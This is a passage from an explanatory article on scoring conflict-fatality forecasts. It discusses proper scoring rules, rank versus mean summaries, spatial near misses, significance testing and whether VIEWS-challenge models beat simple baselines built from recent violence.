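As with calibration checks, the evaluator can avoid the problem by grouping cases by the forecast or by something else known when the forecast was made. For example, she could score cells with a death in the 12 months before the forecast separately from all other cells, including quiet months in both groups.

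### Weighting the thresholds

Another way to emphasise large death tolls is to keep every cell-month and change the weight on each threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where the weight w(x) depends on the number of deaths x being asked about, and not on the number y that occurred. The weighted version is still a sum of Brier scores, now with fixed weights, so it stays proper. The last column of the table above uses a weight of 1 from 50 deaths upwards and 0 below. The honest forecast is again the best. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting the top 5% of values in this way put the perfect forecaster first, at 0.018, and the extremist far behind, at 0.575.

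Taking logarithms is a special case of threshold weighting. Substituting u = ln(x + 1) into the logged CRPS gives a threshold-weighted CRPS with w(x) = 1/(x + 1). The question "will anyone die?" then gets a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, while "will more than 100 people die?" gets 0.01. The dispute over logged counts is therefore about how much weight each question should get, and other weightings are possible. An evaluator could give a weight of 1 to every threshold below 1,000 deaths and 0 to the rest. No cell-month could then add more than 1,000 to the total, but a forecast would get the same score whether 1,000 or 120,000 people died that month.

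Weighting only the high thresholds makes the score depend even more on a few battles, and it can favour the wrong model. If no outcome exceeds the threshold during the test period, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast put above it, and the forecast with the least scores best. In a year without a major war, a CRPS weighted to count only 1,000 deaths and above would therefore mostly reward forecasts that gave such a war little probability. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 100 outcomes from a distribution prone to extremes, comparing a forecast that partly allowed for the extremes with one that ignored them. As the threshold rose, their significance test stopped favouring the better forecast and increasingly favoured the worse one. They also found that weighted scores were generally little better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad.

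### Country ranks, medians and means

Ranking the models separately in each country gives every country equal influence, however many people died there. Mittermaier and colleagues scored their main model and five baselines in each country and test year, ranked the six, and averaged the ranks. On CRPS, the results were:

| Forecast | Average rank, all countries | Average rank, countries with deaths that year |
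|---|---|---|
| Tree model | 3.70 | 2.43 |
| Always zero | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Last value | 2.60 | 4.24 |
| Last 12 months | 2.38 | 3.55 |
| Last 12 months with neighbours | 2.32 | 2.83 |
| Last 240 months | 4.85 | 3.91 |

The tree model beat the zero forecast on average CRPS in every year, but it ranks only fifth over all countries because it never submits 1,000 zeros. Its first stage always gives a small chance of violence, even in places with no history of it. In each year, at least 39 of the 80 countries had no deaths, and there the zero forecast and the rules based on recent local deaths mostly get a perfect score and share first place. A single draw of 5 deaths among 1,000 adds only 5 × 0.001² = 0.000005 to the tree model's CRPS in a cell-month without deaths, but that is enough to put it behind them. The 240-month rule ranks even lower for the same reason, since it appears to draw its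 counts from the whole map.

The tree model ranks first in countries with deaths, which Mittermaier and colleagues interpret as a sign that its forecasts are relatively better where violence occurred. But they selected these countries by their outcomes, so the forecaster's dilemma applies, and the ranking can favor models that overpredict violence. This bias is probably modest, because most cell-months in a violent country are quiet and false alarms there still count. The last-value rule also ranked last, even though it raises the most alarms. Still, ranking the models on countries that had deaths in the year before the forecast would be better evidence.

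The ranks for all countries have a more general weakness. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) examines why average scores and average ranks sometimes favor different models. The researchers drew 100,000 test sets from a normal distribution and compared the true distribution with one that was 15% too narrow. On a score for the 99% quantile, the average score favored the true distribution with 4, 28 or 100 outcomes per test set. The average rank favored the narrow distribution with 4 or 28 outcomes and the true one only with 100. The median score was wrong in the same cases.

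The average rank of two models depends on how often each one scores better, while the average score also depends on the size of the difference. A forecast that is too narrow scores slightly better in most test sets and much worse in the few that contain an extreme outcome. With more outcomes per test set, most sets include some extremes, and the two measures agree.

Corani and colleagues found the same disagreement in 30,490 series of daily retail sales, most of them with many zeros. For the 99.5% quantile, a Poisson distribution had the better average rank at every test length up to the maximum of 28 days. The better average score went to the negative binomial, which allows for spikes and is the distribution researchers generally recommend for such data.

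Ranks and averages of CRPS agreed in their tests, but cell-months are a harder case. Suppose a cell has a 1% chance of 100 deaths each month. The chance that it stays quiet for a whole year is 0.99¹², or 89%. The zero forecast therefore beats the accurate one in nearly nine out of ten such cells, even though the accurate one has the better expected score. Ranking the forecasts by median score or by share of wins would put "always zero" first.

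Corani and colleagues conclude that the mean is the right summary after dividing each series' score by a measure of its usual size in the training data. Three such measures led to the same choice of model in all their tests. All three are zero in a cell with no recorded deaths, so conflict researchers would have to calculate them over larger regions. This scaling would also give more weight to regions with little violence.

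### Near misses in space

All of these remedies still score each cell separately, so a forecast that is one cell off is penalized twice, once for the false alarm and once for the miss. Forecasters call this the double penalty.

Mittermaier and colleagues simulated how much misplaced forecasts would raise the yearly scores. They generated cell-months with death tolls below 1,000 and the same share of violent cell-months as each test year, and gave each violent one a forecast centred on its true toll. They then swapped some of these forecasts with all-zero forecasts from quiet cell-months. For every 10% they swapped, CRPS rose by 0.018 with the 2018 share of violence and by 0.027 with the 2023 share.

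Each swap adds about twice the cell's deaths to the error, so a forecaster who knows every death toll but puts more than half of the deaths in the wrong cell does worse than "always zero". The tree model's average lead of 0.007 over the best baseline equals the gain from putting roughly 3% to 4% more forecasts in the right cell. With large random errors in the tolls, a swap has less than half the effect, and the same lead equals the gain from at least twice as many additional correct placements. Mittermaier and colleagues infer that the lead is a real improvement. The simulation shows that the lead isn't trivially small, but luck could produce one of that size.

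The double penalty gives forecasters a reason to spread the risk. If 100 deaths are equally likely to occur in any of nine adjacent cells, giving each cell a one-in-nine chance adds a penalty of 100 × (8/9)² = 79.0 in the cell where they occur and 100 × (1/9)² = 1.2 in each of the other eight. The total is 88.9, lower than the 100 for forecasting no deaths. Naming one cell with certainty does better than spreading the risk only if the chosen cell is right more than 56% of the time.

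Good forecasters who are unsure of the location can therefore be expected to produce blurred maps. Thomas Schincariol objects to such maps in *The geometry of conflict*, comparing them to a smoothed photograph. In his example, on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 cells and his own model did so in 8. More than seven deaths actually occurred in 7 cells. Comparing these counts is a little unfair to VIEWS. A forecast average of eight deaths can mean a small chance of many deaths, so counting cells above a cut-off doesn't show whether the risks were right.

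Other measures give a forecast credit for being close to the right place. The earth mover's distance treats the forecast as heaps of earth on the map and measures the least work needed to rearrange them into what happened, where work is the amount moved times the distance. A forecast of 100 deaths one cell away from the right place scores 100, and three cells away it scores 300. Schincariol uses this distance to find past conflicts that resemble a current one.

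In 2019, Greene, Hegre, Hoyles and Colaresi adapted the idea for scoring. Their pseudo-earth mover divergence, or pEMDiv, also works when the forecast and actual totals differ, and it measures distance in time as well as space. The organisers of the 2020–21 competition used it alongside squared error because, as Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) explain in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War*, accuracy in location differs from accuracy in size. The two measures ranked entries differently for October 2020, when two of the four best cell-level entries on pEMDiv were not among the top three on squared error.

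Distance measures also create a bad incentive. In the earlier example, all 100 deaths occur in one cell of a three-by-three grid, and each cell is equally likely. If a move to any adjacent cell, including diagonally, counts as one step, a forecast that puts all 100 in the centre has an expected earth mover's distance of 89. Spreading them evenly, which matches the forecaster's average belief, gives 128. The earth mover's distance therefore encourages forecasters to concentrate deaths in the centre, whereas CRPS encourages them to spread deaths out. The evaluator also has to decide how many steps are as bad as one missed death, which the data can't settle.

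A simpler option is to add up the cells in larger zones and score the totals, as Schincariol does in part of his evaluation. A near miss within a zone is then not penalized, but one across a zone border is still penalized twice. For probabilistic forecasts, this requires draws with the same number to describe the same possible future in every cell. But Mittermaier and colleagues pick each cell's non-zero draws at random, so adding them up would treat neighbouring cells as independent and make the total for a war zone look far more certain than it is.

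## Is a small gain more than chance?

Over six test years, the best models by Mittermaier and colleagues beat the best baselines by an average of 0.007 in CRPS, or about 1,100 deaths of forecast error a year. Six other years might have produced a larger lead or none.

A useless model can look good by chance. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, give the example of a random walk, a series that moves by a random amount at each step. The best possible forecast repeats the last value, so a complex model can get a lower error only by chance. A large enough test would show that the complex model is no better.

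### Comparing forecasts in pairs

To measure a gain, an evaluator scores both forecasts on the same cell-months and subtracts one score from the other, which removes most of the noise. The tree model's yearly CRPS has a standard deviation of 0.46 across the six years, because death tolls differed widely. Its yearly lead over the forecast of zero everywhere has a standard deviation of only 0.0026, because a massacre that both forecasts missed adds nearly the same amount to both scores.

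The economists Diebold and Mariano published the standard test for such differences in 1995. For a conflict model and a baseline, it works like this:

1. Subtract the model's score from the baseline's in every cell-month, so that a positive number means the model did better.
2. Average these gains over all cells in each month.
3. Average the monthly gains over the T months of the test to get the mean gain.
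4. Estimate the variance of the mean gain as [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_K)] / T, where γ_k is the covariance between monthly gains k months apart.
5. Divide the mean gain by the square root of that variance. If the forecasts were equally good, the result would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time in a long test.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the result as essentially a robust t-statistic and note that it works with a wide class of scores.

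The variance estimated in step 4 can be negative when the test is short. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens frequently when forecasts look several steps ahead. For example, four monthly gains of 3, 1, 3 and 1 have γ₀ = 1 and γ₁ = −0.75. With K = 1 the bracket equals −0.5, so the standard error cannot be calculated. The usual rule for forecasts h months ahead is to include covariances up to h − 1 months apart. The challenge's December forecasts have a lead time of 14 months, so they would need covariances up to 13 months apart, but a test year has only 12 months.

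According to *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, a retrospective on the test, it was meant for comparing forecasts, and much of the later literature misuses it to compare models on held-out past data. To compare models, the paper recommends simpler methods that use the full sample. The true-future forecasts fit the test's original purpose because the teams filed them in advance, while the six past windows are used to compare models. Conflict researchers will probably keep using held-out years, though, because full-sample methods usually penalise a model for its number of parameters, and there is no agreed way to count these for a forest of decision trees.

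### How many independent observations?

The test averages over cells first because cell-months are far from independent. If a model underestimates the fighting in one cell, it will probably underestimate it in the next cell along the same front, and again a month later. All twelve forecasts for a year also come from the same October data, so a temporary lull in the fighting that month can make the forecasts too low all year.

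Most cells also contribute almost nothing to the comparison. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* reports that only 1,168 of the 13,110 cells had any deaths between August 2024 and July 2025. Three places in the region (Israel with the Palestinian territories, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Sudan) together had about 42,500 deaths.

If observations come in groups of m, and the gains within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average gain is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent observations. Dividing the number of observations by that factor gives the effective sample size.

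In a made-up test of 10,000 cell-months, the model and the baseline tie in the 9,900 quiet ones. The other 100 belong to five wars with 20 cell-months each, and wars A and B are in the same country. The model beats the baseline by 3 points of CRPS in every cell-month of war A, 2 in war B and 1 in war C, and it loses by 1 in war D and 1.5 in war E. The total gain is 20 × 3.5 = 70 points, so the average is 0.007 per cell-month. To get the standard error of that average, the evaluator squares the total gain of each independent unit, adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by 10,000. Strictly, she should subtract the mean first, but here it is too small to matter.

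| Unit treated as independent | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-month | 0.0019 | 3.8 |
| War | 0.0083 | 0.8 |
| Country | 0.0108 | 0.6 |

The same gain looks decisive with standard errors calculated by cell-month, but is smaller than its standard error when calculated by war. The standard error by war is 4.5 times as large (√20, for 20 cell-months per war) because the example gives every cell-month in a war the same gain (ρ = 1). With ρ = 0.5, it would be 3.2 times as large.

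### Resampling whole wars

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Sort the cell-months into groups that are plausibly independent, such as wars or countries.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, and keep all the cell-months of each group drawn.
3. Compute the mean gain.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

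*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested language models on forecasting questions. Each model made five forecasts per question, so the researchers resampled whole questions, keeping the five forecasts together. One of their trained models improved the Brier score by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.026, but the 99% interval included zero.

In the five-war example, about one resample in five shows no gain or a loss. The bootstrap is unreliable with so few groups, and splitting wars into smaller groups would only bring back the false precision.

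A block bootstrap resamples time by drawing runs of consecutive months. For the challenge, a natural block is a whole test year, since all the forecasts for that year share one origin. The tree model beat every baseline in all six test years, so every resample would show a gain and the interval would exclude zero. Resampling can't produce a year in which the model lost to a baseline, because the data contain no such year.

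Economists have developed tests for panels, meaning many units followed over time. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2024), in *Comparing forecasting performance with panel data*, test the average gain over all units and periods and the gain within clusters, and apply the tests to the International Monetary Fund's country forecasts and private ones. An earlier working paper of the same name, by Timmermann and Zhu, covers the case of many units in a single period, where a test is possible only under conditions on how errors are related across units. A single year of conflict forecasts is close to this case, so the evaluator would have to assume that errors in different cells are nearly unrelated apart from a few shared influences. That assumption is hard to defend for cells on the same front.

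### Intervals in conflict forecasting papers

Mittermaier and colleagues report scores to four decimals without an interval or a test for any difference. The baseline tables by Hegre and colleagues also lack both. The 2020 revision of VIEWS used a threshold of half a standard error for dropping models, which is only a quarter of what a conventional test requires.

In *The geometry of conflict*, Schincariol gives 95% intervals for his model's advantage over VIEWS. He takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' squared errors for each cell in each half-year, which gives just over 6,000 cases. The average is 0.05 in favour of his model, which did better in over 62% of cases. But his formula for the interval divides by the square root of the number of cases, which treats neighbouring cells as independent. He also groups active cells into 111 conflict zones over the four half-years, or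 roughly 54 cases per zone. If the advantage were the same throughout each zone, the interval should be about seven times wider.

His comparison by zone is more convincing. It counts each zone once per half-year, and the average log ratio for the error in total deaths is 0.708. But the same war can appear in all four half-years, so the number of separate conflicts is probably closer to 28 than to 111. Averaging log ratios also gives a skirmish the same weight as a major war, so a model can score better on this measure and still have the larger average error.

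### Many models on the same years

Suppose none of the challenge's 24 contributions, counting the country-level ones, is better than the baseline and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of models, so each would have to pass at 0.2%. This is too strict when models make similar errors, as conflict models do because most of them rely on past violence. The Reality Check allows for this similarity. In each of thousands of repetitions, the evaluator resamples the wars or years, using the same sample for every model. The evaluator then subtracts each model's gain in the real data from its gain in the resampled data, which simulates a world where no model has skill, and records the largest result. The best real gain is significant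 only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The number of significant wins depends on the choice of correction. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting app, includes a trial of ten models on 59 series from the M4 competition. One step ahead, the best of the ten had a lower error than a simple benchmark in 78% of the series. The win was significant in 20% of the series under the Reality Check and in 47% under a related test for superior predictive ability (SPA), which is less affected by clearly poor models. On average, 4.6 of the ten models could not be ruled out as the best at the 90% confidence level. Twelve steps ahead, the model chosen beforehand by cross-validation beat the benchmark in 36% of the series, and significantly in 8%.

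The problem also applies to experts. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) examined economists' forecasts of US data in Bloomberg surveys. After controlling for luck, they found very little evidence that any individual could beat a simple average of the others' forecasts.

### What the simulation measures

Mittermaier and colleagues wrote that their gains, which looked tiny, might come from random components of the modelling or be irrelevant in practice. They ran the simulation with misplaced forecasts to find out.

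The simulation starts from near-perfect forecasts, each made of 1,000 Poisson draws centred on the true toll, and replaces a growing share of them with all-zero forecasts. The researchers also added noise by shifting the centres by random amounts of up to 50 deaths. Without the shifts, as the share of near-perfect forecasts fell from 100% to 10%, CRPS rose from 0.007 to 0.172 in the 2018 setting and from 0.010 to 0.252 in the 2023 setting. That is an average rise of 0.018 to 0.027 for each 10% of forecasts replaced.

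At that rate, a lead of 0.007 is equivalent to moving 44 to 50 violent cell-months a year to the right place. The researchers argue that, with so many quiet cell-months, scores can differ only within a narrow range, so a small difference can represent a lot of skill. They found similar patterns for the interval and log scores, which makes them "confident" that the lead is a real improvement and not random variation.

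The first half of the argument is sound, but the conclusion about random variation does not follow. The researchers chose the accuracy levels themselves and never simulated a baseline competing with a model over many different years. Their experiment therefore shows how much accuracy a difference of 0.007 can represent, but not how often a model with no advantage would lead by that much. To find that out, they would need to simulate many years of whole wars, score both forecasts on each, and look at the spread of the differences. Retraining the model with different random seeds would address their other worry, about randomness in the modelling.

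The conversion from score to accuracy also depends on how deadly the simulated months are. The penalty for a misplaced forecast is about twice the deaths involved, so a penalty of 0.018 to 0.027 implies an average of 11 to 13 deaths per violent cell-month. In the real data for 2022, the average was about 107. With that average, a score difference of 0.007 corresponds to only about five average violent cell-months.

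By the same arithmetic, forecasting zero everywhere would score about 0.09 in the simulated 2018. The tree model scored 0.130 in the real 2018, which was better than the zero forecast's real score but worse than its simulated one. Comparing the model's real score with simulated scores therefore doesn't show how accurate it is.

### How many years would be enough?

The lead recurs across test years, which is better evidence that the improvement is real. The yearly CRPS figures that Mittermaier and colleagues publish are enough for a rough paired test if each test year counts as one observation. With six years, the mean gain must be at least 2.57 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level.

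| Comparison | Mean yearly gain | Standard deviation | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model over always zero | 0.0128 | 0.0026 | 11.9 |
| Tree model over last 12 months with neighbours | 0.0117 | 0.0126 | 2.3 |
| Best model over best baseline, chosen each year | 0.0070 | 0.0040 | 4.4 |
| Tree model over its version with regional models | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | 1.0 |

The gain over the zero forecast is very unlikely to be chance. The gain over the rule with neighbours falls just short of significance because half of the six-year total came from 2023, which inflated the standard deviation. A cruder test counts only which forecast did better each year. If the model and this baseline were equally good, the model would win all six years one time in 64. In the third row, choosing the best baseline after seeing the results favours the baselines, while choosing the best of three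 models favours the models. The last comparison is unresolved.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly 8 × (standard deviation / gain)² + 2 years. The two columns use standard deviations close to those in the third and second rows above.

| True gain in CRPS | Years needed, standard deviation 0.004 | Years needed, standard deviation 0.013 |
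|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.007 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.0035 | 12 | 110 |
| 0.001 | 130 | 1,300 |

These figures are rough because six years of data give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, which would multiply the number of years needed by 0.4 to 6. The formula also treats years as independent, although some wars last several years. Viselli notes in seminar slides on comparing forecasts that short samples have little power and that conditions change over very long ones. The UCDP event data begin in 1989 and a model needs at least a decade of training data, so evaluators have about 25 possible test years. That might be enough to confirm a gain of 0.007 over a fixed local baseline, but not to distinguish two models whose scores differ by 0.001.

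## Do forecasting models beat the baselines?

For past years, the best grid-cell models have beaten every simple baseline on CRPS, usually by a few percent. The evidence is weaker for forecasts submitted before the months they covered, and in February 2025 a rule that repeats the previous twelve months of violence was scoring better than every model. Models also do much better against the baselines where a war is already under way than where one is about to start.

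### The 2020–21 competition

Fifteen teams entered the 2020–21 VIEWS competition, which asked for forecasts of changes in the log of conflict deaths in Africa. They forecast a past test period and the six months from October 2020 to March 2021, which were then still in the future. Hegre and colleagues later concluded that, among the entries, complex models trained on large datasets were the best individual tools for the task. They also reported that a forecast of "no change" beat most of the entries on common measures.

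The choice of measure explains part of this. TADDA favours forecasts of no change, so a model that loses to a baseline on it may still have skill. Squared error is a fairer test. In the country-level comparison by Bracher and colleagues, the VIEWS ensemble had a squared error 30% lower than that of a no-change forecast. But the plain average of each country's last nine months achieved 93% of that improvement, so the ensemble's error was only about 3% lower than the average's.

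Vesco and colleagues combined all the entries into one forecast and found it significantly better than the average entry. This is an easy test to pass under squared error, because the mean of several forecasts never has a larger error than the forecasts have on average. If one team predicts a change of +1, another predicts −1 and nothing changes, each has an error of 1 and their mean has an error of 0. Combining forecasts is still good practice, but a comparison with the average entry doesn't show whether the combination beat the best entry or a simple baseline.

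### Six past years on the grid

The fullest published comparison for cell-months, by Mittermaier and colleagues, tests three versions of their tree model on 2018 to 2023. One is trained on the whole test area, one consists of six regional models, and the third picks the better of the two for each region. The table compares the best version in each year with the best of the five VIEWS baselines that year. The last column uses the organisers' log scores for the baselines, which were calculated after converting every forecast to 1,000 draws. The gains in that column are approximate because the organisers' scores are given to only two decimals.

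| Year | Best tree model, CRPS | Best baseline, CRPS | Gain, CRPS | Gain, interval score | Gain, binned log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1443 (last 240 months) | 9.9% | 23.6% | 15% |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1068 (with neighbours) | 5.4% | 17.0% | 17% |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1230 (with neighbours) | 4.1% | 8.3% | 7% |
| 2021 | 0.9243 | 0.9279 (with neighbours) | 0.4% | −0.6% | 6% |
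| 2022 | 1.1263 | 1.1311 (with neighbours) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2234 (last 240 months) | 3.9% | 1.3% | 14% |

The best tree model beats the baselines on both CRPS and the log score in all six years. The log score is steadier evidence because a single very large death toll cannot dominate it. Even if the baselines' unrounded scores were as low as rounding allows, the tree model would still be ahead every year, though only by about 1% in 2020.

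On the interval score, the one clear exception is 2021, when the rule built from each cell's own last 12 months beat the best tree model, 17.87 to 17.98. The cell with the year's largest massacre probably explains this result. The gap of 0.11 per cell-month adds up to about 17,000 points over the year. In that cell, each death added to the upper bound lowers the score by 20 points in the month of the massacre and raises it by one point in each of the twelve months, so an interval about 2,100 deaths wider would account for the whole difference. The best tree model won by 0.2% in 2022 and 1.3% in 2023, but other versions of it lost. In 2023 only the version trained on the whole area beat the rule with neighbours.

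The regional models were the weakest of the three versions, and in 2021 they lost to the rule with neighbours on CRPS too. Mittermaier and colleagues found no benefit from separate models, which they had hoped would pick up differences between, say, the Sahel and the Middle East. But the loss from splitting the map was small, so a future model could add data that exist for only one region.

The advantage also depends on forecasting whole distributions. When Mittermaier and colleagues reduced each distribution to its most likely value and scored that, their best model looked about as good as the baselines. On absolute error, it beat the best baseline in 2019 (by 0.0001), 2020 and 2021 and lost in the other three years. On squared error, it won in 2018, 2019 and 2023 and lost in the rest. This is a harsh test, because the most likely value is not the ideal summary for either score.

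The choice of algorithm still matters. When Mittermaier and colleagues replaced the trees in the first step, which estimates the chance of any deaths, with a logistic regression, performance was worse by a factor of two to three on average. Their inputs include geography, natural resources, population, climate and some economic data as well as past violence. They don't report a score for a version that uses only past violence, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the extra inputs and how much from better use of the same history.

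The VIEWS organisers planned to combine the entries too. Hegre and colleagues describe one scheme that draws from each entry in inverse proportion to its CRPS. The tree model's six-year average was 0.436 and that of the forecast of zero everywhere was 0.449, so a combination of just those two would take 50.7% of its draws from the model and the rest from the forecast of zero. The organisers also meant to try dropping weak entries first, which would matter far more than the weights.

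### The true-future test

The true-future test covers July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025, PRIO reported that conflictology, the organisers' baseline built from recent death counts, was leading for both countries and grid cells. Based on UCDP's release dates, at most seven of the twelve months had been scored by then.

The closest rivals at the country level were also fairly simple. PRIO named a Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius, in which countries move between a few states of conflict, and a Bayesian negative binomial regression by Brandt. For grid cells, it described the Munich centre's tree models as the next top contenders. It named neither of the challenge's two transformer teams, one of which, from Turin, used pre-trained networks for its country forecasts. Mittermaier and colleagues write that deep learning has not yet fulfilled its potential in conflict forecasting, probably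 because there are so few violent cases to learn from.

The baseline led even though the organisers' program does not adjust for its having only 12 draws. It may also have been lucky in its timing, because a rule that repeats recent counts does well in a year when the main wars go on. The baseline's twelve months ran from May 2023 to April 2024 and so included the first seven months of the war in Gaza. Two cells in Israel and the Palestinian territories were among the deadliest of the following year, and the rule would have put a high risk on both. In 2023, after the truce in Tigray, the same rule did far worse than a forecast of zero.

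The final result is harder to establish. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Mittermaier and colleagues report that the VIEWS team's evaluation ranked their models "first among all contributions" for grid cells. That ranking does not necessarily mean the models beat the baseline, because Hegre and colleagues use "contributions" for the teams' entries and "benchmark models" for their own baselines. They had also ruled that the 12-month rules, which they added late, would not count against the entrants. In February 2025, the tree models led the teams named for grid cells but trailed conflictology. If that order was unchanged in June, the February standings and the 2026 claim would both be accurate.

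The organisers had promised a full evaluation article for the autumn of 2025. PRIO's report on that year, submitted in February 2026, mentions a closing event for the participants, a public leaderboard and the article that introduced the challenge, but no evaluation article, and it does not name a winner. The published statements support the conclusion that the tree models were the best entry for grid cells, but they do not establish whether those or any other models beat the 12-month baseline. Even a prize would not settle this, because the scoring committee could also weigh other qualities, such as originality and ease of replication.

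The margin was probably small in either direction. In the past windows from 2019 to 2022, the whole-area tree model beat the rule with neighbours by 0.003 to 0.006 in CRPS, or about 500 to 900 deaths of forecast error a year, a lead that a single cell could reverse.

Canada's Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces launched another public test in 2024, the challenge *Fast Forward – Forecasting Global Emerging Threats*. Ten teams are forecasting deaths in armed conflict and must supply machine-generated explanations of their models' output. VIEWS compiled the training data that all the teams use and is helping with the scoring. PRIO expected the challenge to end in 2026.

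### Yes-or-no forecasts

Tests of yes-or-no forecasts show more directly how much of a model's skill comes from past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model of state-based violence in grid cells that has only four inputs, all measures of a cell's exposure to earlier conflict in time and space. It derives them with Gaussian processes, a method that fits smooth curves to noisy data. The paper compares the result with published scores for successive versions of the VIEWS system:

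| Forecast | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| VIEWS baseline model | 0.632 | 0.049 |
| VIEWS baseline + conflict history | 0.892 | 0.225 |
| VIEWS baseline + conflict history + social and natural geography | 0.923 | 0.227 |
| VIEWS, all themes | 0.913 | 0.245 |
| VIEWS ensemble | 0.948 | 0.277 |
| Four measures of exposure to conflict | 0.932 | 0.270 |

Adding conflict history to the VIEWS baseline model raises average precision by 0.176. Everything else in VIEWS, including combining many models, raises it by another 0.052, so conflict history accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. The model with four inputs comes within 0.007 of the full ensemble and beats it in the first three months of the forecast.

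Adding geography raises the ROC area by 0.03 but average precision by only 0.002. A plausible reason is that geography helps a model rule out deserts and other empty places. This improves the ranking of quiet cells but does little to sort the dangerous ones.

These scores are strong evidence that most of the predictive information comes from past violence. They don't show that a trained model is needed to use it, because none of the rows is a simple rule, such as ranking cells by the number of violent months in the past year. The four-input model also appears to have benefited somewhat from combining several models' predictions, which a simple rule would not do.

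### What the newer models have beaten

Several recent grid-level papers report gains, and each of them chose different opponents.

| Model | Inputs | Compared with | Simple history rule included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree models, by Mittermaier and colleagues | Past violence, geography, population, climate, some economic data | Five VIEWS baselines | Yes, three 12- or 240-month rules and the last value |
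| HydraNet, by von der Maase | Past violence only | "No change" and published VIEWS results from 2020 | Last value only |
| DynAttn, in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* | Many predictors, which the model selects from | Four other statistical and machine-learning models and the VIEWS forecasts | None named |
| ShapeFinder, in *The geometry of conflict* | Past deaths only | The VIEWS ensemble | None named |

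HydraNet, a neural network, forecasts all three UCDP types of violence at once. von der Maase compared one version with fixed settings to the combined VIEWS forecast, and he stresses how few inputs HydraNet needs. The model can produce whole distributions, but he evaluated only single-number forecasts. His "no change" benchmark is a historical baseline, but a weak one for ranking cells. It uses only which cells were violent in the latest month, about one in a hundred, and treats all the others as equally safe. A rule that counted violent months over a year, in the cell and around it, would rank many more of the places at risk.

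The abstract of *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* reports that the model was substantially more accurate than all its rivals at lead times of one to twelve months, and that the rivals' performance degraded severely on the grid. Some of these rivals were unlikely to do well. Prophet assumes a seasonal pattern, and the paper's comparison table describes it as best suited to seasonal business data. DynENet, a linear model by some of the same researchers, assumes normally distributed errors, which fits badly when 99% of outcomes are zero. The other two, LSTM and PatchTST, are neural networks that usually need long series. A rule that repeats the last twelve months would have needed less computing power than any of them and, judging by the VIEWS challenge, would have been harder to beat.

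Schincariol's ShapeFinder model forecasts from past conflicts that resemble the current one. Its lead over the VIEWS ensemble is evidence that it beats the baselines only if VIEWS does, and at the country level VIEWS led a nine-month average by only about 3%. *The geometry of conflict* gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in which the VIEWS forecast closely mirrors the previous year's deaths, spread over the surrounding cells, much as the 12-month rule with neighbours would do.

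These researchers could easily add the missing comparison, because the VIEWS organisers have published the code for their baselines and the rules need only the death counts that all these models already use. They would need to score the rules as distributions, because reducing the 12-month rule to a single number discards most of its information and gives a forecast of zero for most violent cells. So far, the papers show only that the new models beat other models, which is a weaker claim than beating recent history.

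### Where violence continues and where it begins

An average over all cell-months combines two tasks: forecasting how a current war will develop and warning of onset, which is violence in a place that has been peaceful. Hegre and colleagues write that even very sophisticated models in the 2020–21 competition tended to miss onsets.

On a fine grid, onset needs a careful definition. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* counted 1,168 cells with deaths between August 2024 and July 2025. If there were about 1,700 violent cell-months in that period, as in 2023, the average violent cell had deaths in one or two months of the year, and even twice as many would put the average under three. Most cells in a war zone therefore stop and restart several times, and a death in March after two months without any rarely marks the start of a new conflict. A stricter definition would count a cell-month as a possible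 onset only if neither the cell nor any of its neighbours had a death in the previous 12 months.

Under that definition, every draw in the 12-month rules is zero. The rule with neighbours therefore gives onset zero probability in all these places, so comparing a model with it is the same as comparing the model with "always zero". A model that scored slightly worse than the baseline on the whole map could still be the only one of the two that ever gives a new war a probability above zero.

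The evidence that models do this well is weak. Mittermaier and colleagues show examples of both kinds of error. In a cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of their model's draws were zero, but a significant number of people died. The model also gave a noticeable chance of violence to cells that stayed quiet. Most were next to active fighting, where the model could predict that the area was dangerous but not which cell would be hit. Its forecasts for these cells were similar to those for cells that had low-level violence.

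Mittermaier and colleagues found their model better at predicting where people would die than when, and they cite work by Mueller and Rauh and by Bazzi and colleagues that found the same for other systems. The model's forecasts for a given cell changed over the year but rarely rose and fell with the actual deaths. This fits with past violence being the dominant input. Poverty, terrain and political exclusion change too slowly to show which month violence will come, and past violence is little help in forecasting for a place that has had none.

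Some models are not designed to forecast the onset of conflict. ShapeFinder first marks likely conflict zones using deaths from the previous 12 months, so it concentrates on places with recent fighting. This is a sensible way to improve forecasts of current wars, but it means that ShapeFinder's wins over VIEWS are evidence only about forecasting the continuation of conflict.
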